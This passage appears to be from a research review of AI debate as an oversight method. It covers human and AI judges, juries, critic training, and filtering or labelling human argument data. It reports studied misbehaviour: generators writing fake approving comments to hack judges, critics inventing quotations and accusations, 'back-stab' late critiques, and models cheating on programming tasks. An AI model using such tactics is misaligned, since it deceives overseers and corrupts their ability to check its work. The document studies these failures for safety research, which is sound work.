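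Further replies rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the first critique agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. An independent critique was enough, at least for problems where a judge can test a specific objection, such as an input that makes a program fail.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics and found gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. But in one pairing where the critic had helped, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains part of the fall, but the researchers suspect that the judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

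Julian Michael, who led the human debate study at New York University, objected in the comments that the setup was not adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the solution and nobody had to defend a wrong answer. The team accepted this description. Their results show when a judge can benefit from an honest but fallible critic, but a critic trying to deceive the same judge could exploit its trust.

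### What sways AI judges

AI judges respond to presentation as well as content. They sometimes change their verdict when researchers swap the order of two answers or pad one with harmless extra text. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger models do this less often than weaker ones but still do it.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that plain explanations misled AI judges about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. They gave 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers. A plain explanation cut this by 12.7 points and a persuasive one by 12.5. Other models rated how rhetorical the explanations were, and across 41 persuasion techniques these ratings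 had no correlation with how far the judges were misled.

Explanations mostly made the judges more willing to accept any answer. With a plain explanation, they accepted 87% of right answers, up from 77% without one, and 70% of wrong answers, up from 58%. Acceptance therefore became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right, with the likelihood ratio falling from about 1.33 to 1.24. Generic text that didn't support the particular answer had no such effect, so the judges were responding to apparent reasons and not just to extra words.

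No opponent replied in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a debate would correct the judges. But it suggests that removing colourful rhetoric from a debater's training would do little to protect judges. A model can mislead them with only a relevant, sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer, and almost any model that can argue can produce one.

### Systematic errors and juries

An opponent's reply doesn't help if the judge rejects the correct objection. Occasional mistakes of this kind average out over many debates, but dishonest debaters can exploit a mistake that most judges make.

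Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposes a partial remedy in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute. He assumes people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, say 1%, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to up to 1% of all questions, chosen by him, with anything he likes. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if her case survives any set of errors that small. A case that depends on a single human judgment would fail, because Bob could overwrite that judgment.

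Bob can't list every answer he would reject, so Irving suggests asking a saved copy of him about each question as it arises. The copy starts fresh each time, much as in the cross-examination rule from the physics debates. Researchers could test it on a random sample of questions to check that it rejects no more than 1%.

People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge. If they steer half of their debates to questions people get wrong, the judge will be wrong half the time. In the comments, Wei Dai, a researcher who writes about AI safety, argued that a specialised claim may also depend on so few human answers that Bob could overwrite all of them, so Alice would lose even when she was right. He also asked how anyone could measure the error rate without an answer key. Irving replied that larger teams of experts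 with more time could provide better answers to compare against, at least for some questions.

Another proposal is to use several judges. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 71% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. In the easiest detective story, where 72% of the judges who explained their verdicts were right, a majority vote of seven independent judges would be right about 90% of the time. In the hardest, where 29% were right, it would be right about 11% of the time.

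Carro and colleagues found some support for human juries. When they combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate brought no further improvement.

Juries of AI models gain much less, because the models share too many mistakes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between judges' errors, $K$ judges reduce random variation in the average error only as much as

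$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* puts this correlation at 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of repeated runs of the same Qwen model. At 0.95, seven runs are worth about 1.04 independent judges. Mixing model families helped less than independent errors would have. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge.

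Discussion among judges can even spread errors. In Carro and colleagues' juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in juries made up of different models with different assigned backgrounds, where outvoted judges who were right switched 18.7% of the time and those who were wrong switched 25.8% of the time. Juries of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while juries of seven copies of one model got slightly worse.

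None of these juries judged debates with deliberately added persuasive moves. A jury would protect against jargon or a fallacy only if its members didn't all fall for the same one. Liu and colleagues showed each of their manipulated debates to about five people and released the responses. Researchers could use those responses, without a new experiment, to roughly estimate how often one move fools several jurors.

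## Does training two debaters against each other reward evidence over rhetoric?

If a bad habit makes a model lose to its opponent, debate training should remove it, even if the model learned it from people. Arnesen and colleagues suggest how this could happen. A judge who hears only one speech may accept an unsupported assertion, but the same assertion looks weak next to a speech that quotes the story being debated. The debater who made the assertion loses, so training makes such assertions rarer.

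Training two debaters against each other doesn't guarantee that evidence is rewarded over rhetoric, because both can use the same trick. At the strength measured in the detective-story experiment, a persuasive move would raise one of two evenly matched debaters' chance of winning from 50% to 59%. If both used it, each would be back at 50%, and a debater who then gave it up would fall to 41%. Training would therefore encourage both to use the move, although neither would end up winning more often. It would discourage the move only if the opponent's speech made it backfire.

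### Early results from reading debates

The first encouraging results involved no training. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. To make a debater more persuasive, they let it write up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges then chose the right answer in 88% of debates and AI judges in 76%. In consultancy, where a single AI argues for an assigned answer, the figures were 78% and 54%.

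AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. To see why, Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, with one rating for defending right answers ($E_C$) and another for defending wrong ones ($E_I$). When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_I - E_C)/400}}$$

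Accuracy therefore depends only on the gap between the two ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal and 76% when the right answer has a 200-point advantage. More persuasive debaters had larger gaps in favour of the right answer. In consultancy, picking the most persuasive arguments helped the wrong side more than the right side.

Arnesen and colleagues point out that the AI judge in that study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad. They also consider the trend ambiguous among the strongest debaters.

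Their own experiment tested whether training has the same effect. Their Llama model had first learned to imitate debate speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. The later training experiments left out this stage, so this one is the most direct evidence on whether training against an opponent can undo what a model learns by imitation. After reward training, the model beat its imitation-only version 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the model rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward never used the correct answers.

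The trained debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than the imitation-only debater. A consultant trained in a similar way quoted 70% less, though the result was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The team also tested the models with GPT-4o, which had not judged them in training. Debaters who did well with one judge did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned, in part, what worked on its training judge.

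The hypothesis predicts these changes, but a count of quoted words doesn't show that the quotations are good evidence. In the sample debate about the travelling family, the debater arguing that the family was after money quoted the grandfather's complaint about "these '23 models" of vehicle as a sign of disappointment with an investment. The quotation is genuine but hardly relevant. The rise in judge accuracy suggests that the extra quotations were informative on average, but the team didn't measure whether debaters took fewer quotations out of context.

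Debaters' replies to each other don't seem to explain the improvement. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, where debaters couldn't reply, as after two-round debates. The team also combined speeches from consultants who each argued for a different answer without seeing the others' arguments.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Both consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
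| Both consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The judge benefited mostly from seeing both sides together. If the opponent restrained the debater at all, it was probably more by giving the judge a better-supported speech to compare than by exposing tricks.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested debate training with much stronger models in August 2026. Their debates worked as follows:

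1. A generator reads a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and its weights never change.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
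5. Training updates the shared model on both roles.

The judge can solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it. In the debate training, the team used the right answers only to measure results. For comparison, it trained one generator alone against the same judge, as a baseline, and another on the right answers, which gave a rough upper limit.

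To detect reward hacking, the team tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ right solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right solutions and $d$ wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. If the judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, the MCC is 0.61. If the judge later accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 84% to 72%, but the MCC drops to 0.20, because the judge now accepts nearly every solution.

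### What the critic prevented

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to write approving comments into its solutions as if they came from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

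In one example, a secretary types letters from a pile, always taking the top one, and the problem asks in how many orders the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that the ninth letter was always typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, since that letter could already have been typed or could arrive later in the afternoon. The solution included the line "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge accepted the answer, even though this was the baseline, which had no Bob.

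With a critic in training, the generator did not develop this habit, though it still took unjustified shortcuts. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on right answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is small, and the upper limit comes from a single training run. The more important result is that the baseline's accuracy declined after the peak while debate's held steady. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps its peak accuracy is much safer.

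The critic may not be the only reason for this stability. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each training batch went to the generator's solutions. Slower learning could have delayed the hacking by itself. But two attempts to fix the baseline without a critic failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the generator hacked it even faster. Comparison alone doesn't always protect a judge, although it helped in the reading debates.

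### The critic's own tricks

The critic sometimes did what debate is supposed to reward. In one problem, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and assumed that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The critic replied that at this bound the relevant cubic has only one real root, but the problem requires three. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

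But the critic also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and as training went on it rarely confirmed that a solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had instructed this critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. They told another version to attack the solution as strongly as possible. Both ended up behaving the same way, so the reward overrode the instruction to be honest.

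The critic behaved much worse when the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the generator's solution, falsely accused it of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals, and the judge often believed it. When the generator could reply, the judge performed better, and the generator's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the standard judge and no reply. However, the generator's replies also used capitals and accusations. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable without making either debater more honest, as one would expect when both can benefit from the same tricks.

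Another experiment comes closer to testing whether training removes bad habits. The team instructed the generator to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. It did so at first, and at least one solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then restored its accuracy to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. By contrast, a critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training.

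The generator can win honestly by solving the problem, but when its solution is right, the critic has no honest way to win. If the generator solves three quarters of the problems, the critic is in that position for three quarters of its training. An instruction is also easier to override than a habit learned from thousands of examples, so the generator's recovery is only weak evidence about imitation.

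To test whether the critic could learn to help the judge, the team rewarded it only when the judge reached the correct verdict. Progress was slow, even though the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the reward depended only on its own assessment. Convincing this judge of the correct answer was apparently harder than identifying it.

### Why the critics needed word limits

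In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew longer until it won almost every debate, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long arguments, so the team penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This stopped the collapse, although critics allowed 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes still dominated. Khan and colleagues had also limited each debater's argument to 150 words to counter the judges' preference for length.

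A word limit also removes useful explanation. Exposing a subtle error may take more than 150 words, while a false claim that the generator misread the question takes about ten. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and think that debate training will probably produce a hacked judge by default unless developers restrict the players in some way.

The team accepts a dishonest critic because they plan to discard it after training. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney and say that only the generator's first answer matters once training is over. This is reasonable if the goal is a better generator. But people also want critics that help them check answers, and a critic trained this way would still bluff in that role. The generator and critic are also the same model, and the team didn't test whether behaviour learned in one role carries over to other uses.

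### Critics that attacked right answers

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar game in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. Their generator and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, a standard set of competition questions.

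After about 50 training steps in the longer version of the game, the judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotive language. It had also learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab", agreeing with the solution in its first critique and then condemning it in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. The same pattern developed more slowly and less severely when the judge was a copy of Qwen3-30B.

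The generator's accuracy kept rising anyway, which makes sense because the training compared eight attempts at a time and reinforced those with above-average rewards. Suppose harsh critiques cut the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 20% for right solutions and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones. Right solutions still earn more on average, so the generator still learns to solve problems. But if 70% of solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 74% to 42.5%. Debate can therefore improve the generator while making the judge's verdicts much less accurate.

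Wells and colleagues don't treat the comparison between debate and consultancy as settled, because they ran each version once and put more effort into the instructions for debate. They suggest penalising critics when the generator shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

### Picking critiques instead of training a critic

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used selection to simulate training, as Khan and colleagues had. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model scored every solution-critique pair. Choosing the best-scoring of several solutions simulated training the generator, and choosing the most damaging critique simulated training the critic.

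On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference, but the experiment used only 28 questions and could easily have missed a small benefit. Letting the generator reply helped with programming and visual puzzles but hurt with formal proofs. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gains on programming and puzzles, because a generator given the same allowance for extra thinking did worse than debate.

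One published critique shows how a judge can reward something that merely looks like evidence. A solution used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. The judge scored the solution 0.59 after a critique that found no counterexample. A second critique used a network with a centre and two ends as a counterexample, and put the answer there at 4 instead of the formula's 6. The score dropped to zero. The formula is wrong for this network, but so is the critique's answer. From the centre, the walk reaches one end in one step and needs four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The judge reached the right verdict, but a specific number seems to have persuaded it whether or not the number was correct.

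### Why the experiments disagree

Task difficulty is one likely reason. Kenton and colleagues say that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems when training began. If 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic can win at most 5% of the time and has few errors to practise on. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their critic had more errors to find.

The judges also differed in strength. A judge that can redo the calculation doesn't need to trust the critic as much, which would explain why bluffs worked on the weakened Gemini judge and why the Qwen judge resisted them longer than Llama. Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above some level of ability. This is bad news for oversight, though in the Gemini experiment a right of reply made up for part of the judge's weakness.

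Message length may also have mattered. Wells and colleagues capped each message at 768 tokens, or roughly 570 words, nearly four times the largest allowance in the Gemini experiment. Letting the critic speak last probably mattered less than they suggest, because the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini debates, where the judge remained fairly reliable. None of the teams varied difficulty, judge strength and length separately, so nobody knows which mattered most. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 150-word limit would be a cheap first test, at about $250 per run by Wells and colleagues' estimate.

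The disagreement about whether to train the critic may come from the difference between training and selection. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, while Gould and colleagues found a fixed critic sufficient. Training can teach a model a trick that works on every question, but selection can't, because it works on one question at a time. When the Gemini team used only a fifth of its problems, the generator learned to convince the judge on new problems more readily than it learned to solve them. The team's explanation is that a judge's weakness tends to be the same across questions, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. A generator in long training may therefore learn to get past a critic that never changes, in which case selection would make a fixed critic look better than it is.

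### Questions without an answer key

In mathematics debates, a judge has an unusual defence against rhetoric, because the judge can work out the answer itself. The standard Gemini judge often did so at length, which is how it caught some of the critic's bluffs. In the reading debates, the judge could at least rely on marked quotations being real. A judge who has to decide whether a research plan is sensible or a summary is fair has neither protection. Quibbles about wording may also work better in such debates. They rarely won the critic a majority of verdicts in mathematics, where most problems are clearly worded, but a critic can quibble over the wording of almost any question about quality or fairness.

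Developers would also find the failure harder to notice. They could still see a critic winning nearly every debate, but a generator that has learned to fool the judge looks successful because its reward keeps rising. Only the answer key showed that the baseline was getting worse.

Elasky and colleagues say their results from code and logic are not evidence about less clear-cut tasks, and the other teams leave such tasks to future work. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge in place of the answer key. This would catch tricks that work only on weak judges. But if both judges learned from similar text and similar human ratings, a plausible argument that fools one may fool the other, and the trick would then look like an improvement.

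## Can human argument data be filtered or reweighted to remove the tricks?

Developers could also clean the human arguments before a model learns from them. Making a trick rarer in the training set should make it rarer in a model trained by imitation. But this only works for tricks that software can recognise in the text, and software usually can't recognise the most damaging habit in the human consultancies, withholding evidence. Reward training can also make tricks that survive the cleaning common again.

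### How well software detects the tricks

A classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories after learning from labelled examples. Its precision is the share of flagged texts that really contain the trick, and its recall is the share of texts containing the trick that it flags. Researchers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ in an F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

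In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained classifiers on news articles. One separated propaganda from other articles almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98. Finding particular techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear, was harder. Six classifiers that judged one sentence at a time averaged 0.82, and an attempt to mark the exact phrases reached only 0.30. People find marking phrases hard too, and those who labelled the underlying dataset at first agreed poorly about which ones to mark.

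The sentence classifiers are closest to what a developer would need for debates, but they often responded to particular words regardless of how they were used. They could flag a report that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless", or a remark that sugar prices were "languishing". The researchers also excluded "doubt", their term for questioning someone's credibility, from their main analysis because the classifier agreed poorly with human labels. Debaters use this technique constantly, often with good reason.

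Fallacy classifiers have a similar weakness. An appeal to expert opinion is reasonable if the expert is qualified and fallacious if not, so a climate argument that cites a climatologist can look much like one that cites a talk-show host. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that the standard test sets contain almost no valid arguments that resemble fallacies in this way. They had an AI model write some, each matching a fallacious argument in topic and pattern of reasoning, and tested four detectors on them.

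| Detector | Ordinary valid arguments flagged | Valid lookalikes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT, trained on fallacies | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

A panel of three annotators who didn't know the classifier's verdicts checked 72 of the lookalikes and judged 67 valid. The trained classifier still flagged 57% of the confirmed lookalikes from its own dataset, so bad test items don't explain the result. The exact rates are less certain. When Singh and colleagues asked the two Claude models only whether an argument was fallacious, without naming a type, the models flagged fewer lookalikes than ordinary arguments. The researchers also warn that their rates don't predict how well a detector would do on everyday arguments.

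### Dropping or down-weighting flagged arguments

Suppose a developer has 1,000 human arguments, 200 of which use a misleading move, and a detector with 70% recall and 80% precision. This detector is a little worse than Jose and colleagues' average sentence classifier.

1. The detector finds 70% of the 200 arguments, or 140, and misses 60.
2. Those 140 make up 80% of everything it flags, so it flags 175 arguments, including 35 that don't use the move.
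3. Deleting the flagged arguments leaves 825, of which 60 use the move, or 7.3%.

The developer could instead keep the flagged arguments but count each one less in the training loss. If each gets a weight $w$, the move's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{60 + 140w}{825 + 175w}$$

With a weight of 0.2, the share is 88/860, or 10.2%. Down-weighting leaves more of the move in the data than deletion does, but the 35 harmless arguments still count together for as much as seven ordinary ones. A model that matched the frequency in its training data would use the move in about 7% of its speeches after deletion and 10% after down-weighting, compared with 20% without either.

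These figures measure how often the move occurs, not how much it misleads each time. If the detector catches the move equally well in arguments for true and false answers, filtering hardly changes the move's likelihood ratio. A judge who overreacts to the move will see it less often but overreact just as much when it appears.

The 60 arguments that the detector misses are also likely to share the same forms of the move, and the model then learns those forms. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built a toy version of this problem for reward training. A very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a faulty reward gave higher scores to answers with the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The detector caught all of them except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers,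 the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Across six such toy tasks, filtering out the flagged answers also left high rates of the forms that the detector missed.

A more sensitive detector would miss fewer arguments that contain the move but delete more harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 arguments contain the move, a detector with 95% recall and 50% precision would flag 380 arguments and leave the move in only 10 of the remaining 620, or 1.6%. But filtering out the flagged arguments would also remove 190 of the 800 harmless ones, nearly a quarter.

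### Weighting by whether the answer was right

If a developer knows the right answers, they could skip the detector and give less weight to speeches that defended wrong answers. The reading experiments offer some support for this because writers took facts out of context more often when their answer was clearly wrong.

Dropping or downweighting arguments for wrong answers helps more when those arguments use a move much more often than arguments for right answers do. Suppose 500 arguments defend right answers and 500 defend wrong ones, and the move appears in 15% of the first group and 25% of the second. Dropping every argument for a wrong answer only reduces the move's overall frequency from 20% to 15%, and giving those arguments a weight of 0.2 reduces it to 16.7%. Even dropping them all does less than the imperfect detector, because honest debaters use the move too.

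Debate also needs a model that can defend the wrong answer. A model trained only on speeches for right answers would learn from people who usually had good evidence, so it might invent a quotation when the text contains nothing suitable. Down-weighting speeches for wrong answers instead of removing them reduces this risk, because the model still trains on examples of people arguing from a weak position. No known study has tried either method on debate speeches, although the reading debates have answer keys.

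### Why selective evidence gets through

Someone reading a speech can't usually tell what it leaves out. The consultant in the Pashkov story, for example, misled the judge by giving a genuine quotation without mentioning the planted invoice. If the story had contained no invoice, the same words would have made a fair argument. A classifier that sees only the speech has to give both cases the same label.

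A checker therefore needs the source as well. It could work in three steps:

1. Search the whole source for passages that bear on the question, including any that favour another answer.
2. Record a judge's belief in the defended answer after reading the speech alone.
3. Show the judge the strongest omitted passages and record the belief again.

If the judge abandons the belief in the last step, as they probably would after reading about Pashkov's invoice, the speech was misleading. Omission alone doesn't make a speech misleading, since every speaker leaves out most of the story.

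Wei and colleagues had the advantage of a fixed list of evidence for each trial, so their AI auditor could check a prosecutor's claims against it and catch inventions and distortions. But the prosecutor's task was to select evidence from that list, and none of the 11 strategies they class as misaligned is simply leaving evidence out. A speech could therefore pass their audit while omitting a fact that would have mattered to the juror.

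Checking the source is practical for a short story or a trial summary. It is much harder for a scientific literature or a large body of code, where finding the omitted evidence may take as much work as answering the question.

### What a filter removes by mistake

The 35 harmless arguments in the worked case would probably not be a random sample either. The lookalike test suggests that many would be sound arguments that resemble the trick, such as a legitimate appeal to an expert or a warning about a real danger. Deleting these teaches the model to avoid a whole form of argument, even when it is informative. Strong wording can be informative too. If debaters say "the text states this outright" mainly when it does, a filter against emphasis removes a useful signal. Word limits in debate have a similar drawback, since they cut explanation along with padding.

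Filtering is especially likely to remove rebuttals, because a debater who exposes a trick usually has to repeat it. The classifier that flagged the remark about the goalkeeper could also flag a debater who quotes an opponent's insult to object to it. A model trained on the remaining data would have few examples of tricks or of replies to them. It might then lose to an opponent that rediscovers the tricks when trained with reward, which would leave the judge worse off than without filtering.

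A developer can solve part of this problem by leaving the misleading speech in the model's input and training only on the reply, as Saunders and colleagues did for their critique model. The model would learn how people answer the trick without being trained to produce it.

### Labelling the trick instead of deleting it

Another approach keeps the flagged examples but marks them, so that the model ties the unwanted style to the mark. Researchers call this inoculation prompting:

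1. A person or classifier picks out the examples with the unwanted style.
2. The developer adds an instruction to each of them that asks for that style.
3. The model trains on all the examples as usual.
4. The developer leaves the instruction out when using the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model later answered other questions in both languages. When they instead added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French once they removed the instruction.

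They suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted style less surprising, so training has less to change. In a simplified case, the model chooses between a rude opening and a polite one, and the training example is rude. The pressure to make rudeness more likely is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the rude opening. If $p$ is 5% under an ordinary prompt, $1 - p$ is 0.95. If an instruction to be rude raises $p$ to 90%, $1 - p$ falls to 0.10, and the pressure is about a ninth as strong.

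Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on human arguments in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small model not yet taught to follow instructions, on about 24,000 ChangeMyView replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried during training, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post", led to less harassment than the comparison method, which only asked for a respectful reply when the model was used. An AI judge also rated the replies slightly more persuasive, though its ratings may simply reflect their politeness.

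The result held up only partly on newer and larger models. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) repeated the test with two kinds of label, an English instruction and an invented token that users can't type and the developer removes before release. With both, they also added some clean examples without the label. An AI judge scored harassment from 0 to 100 in responses to prompts that didn't ask for it.

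| Harassment score | No label | English instruction | Invented token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.8 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 8.8 | 20.3 | 19.7 |

Labelling helped modestly on two models and more than doubled harassment on the third. Training on these replies, with or without labels, also made every version much less persuasive. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model can learn to argue well from such data without also learning the bad manners, which is what a developer of debaters most wants to know.

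Rudeness is also an easy case, because the model can already follow the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better as labels if they drew more of the behaviour out of the model before training. Models in the detective-story experiment added jargon and fallacies on request, so developers might be able to label those moves. But they can't label a trick that nobody has noticed, and preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

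### Which labelling errors matter

A developer who labels bad examples instead of deleting them should set the detector differently. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data where nearly every example shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait, so deleting examples with the unwanted trait would leave almost nothing. Human debates may be like this, since a single speech can contain both a decisive quotation and an unfair accusation. The researchers set aside the 5% of examples that were clean, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and put the inoculating instruction on everything else. This suppressed the unwanted trait better than labelling every example, and the model kept more of the wanted one.

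They then mislabeled some examples on purpose. Labeling bad examples as clean greatly increased the unwanted trait, while labeling clean examples as bad did little harm. A developer who plans to label arguments should therefore prefer the more sensitive detector from the worked case. It wrongly flags 190 harmless arguments, but they stay in the training set, and only 10 misleading ones are labeled clean.

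### Hidden, not removed

A labelled trait remains in the model and can return. Africa and Holmes trained models on harmful advice with an English instruction as the label. When a user typed that instruction, the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12% to 32% of the time, in the cases where the test was informative. With the invented token, the figure was at most 8%, but the trait returned when the researchers put the token back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that the behaviour also leaked with a special token when developers introduced the token before the final stages of training. Even prompts that negated the label often brought out the behaviour.

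A debate model's ordinary instructions resemble the label a developer would likely put on misleading speeches in the training data. Arnesen and colleagues told their model to win by persuading the judge. If the label is something like "argue to win, whatever the truth", the normal debate prompt might be similar enough to make the model give misleading speeches.

Ward and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour itself with a method called GRAFT. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. Ordinary examples update both sets, while flagged examples update only one, which the developer deletes after training. If the deleted set has learned the trick in general, deleting it should also remove forms of the trick that the detector missed.

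In their largest test, half of the examples showed models cheating on programming tasks, and the detector had found only a fifth of the cheating. The researchers then told the trained models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never did. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%, roughly the same rate as before this training. So even a perfect filter didn't remove an ability the model already had, and persuasive tricks learned in pretraining are abilities of this kind. When the models weren't told to cheat, GRAFT's advantage was less clear, because a model with the same extra parameters but no routing also cheated at a low rate. The researchers trained each version once.

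When Africa and Holmes applied GRAFT to the ChangeMyView replies, harassment fell to about 4 on Qwen and OLMo, far below its level in the labelled versions, but the Gemma run failed a quality check. GRAFT can also remove what the developer wanted to keep. Gemma was supposed to learn to include some history in its advice about extreme sports, but it did so in 13% of answers with GRAFT, compared with 89% with the invented token.

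### Tracing a trick to its training examples

All of these methods start from a guess about which examples are harmful. Attribution methods start from the behaviour instead. They take a piece of the model's output, say a speech with a quotation out of context, and estimate how much each training example contributed to it. If $z$ is the output, $x$ a training example and $\eta$ the learning rate, one training step on $x$ changes the log-probability of $z$ by roughly

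$$\eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

Each gradient is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that text more likely. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on $x$ encourages $z$. The researcher adds up these products over several saved versions of the model, ranks the examples by their totals, deletes the highest-ranked ones and retrains to see whether the trick becomes rarer.

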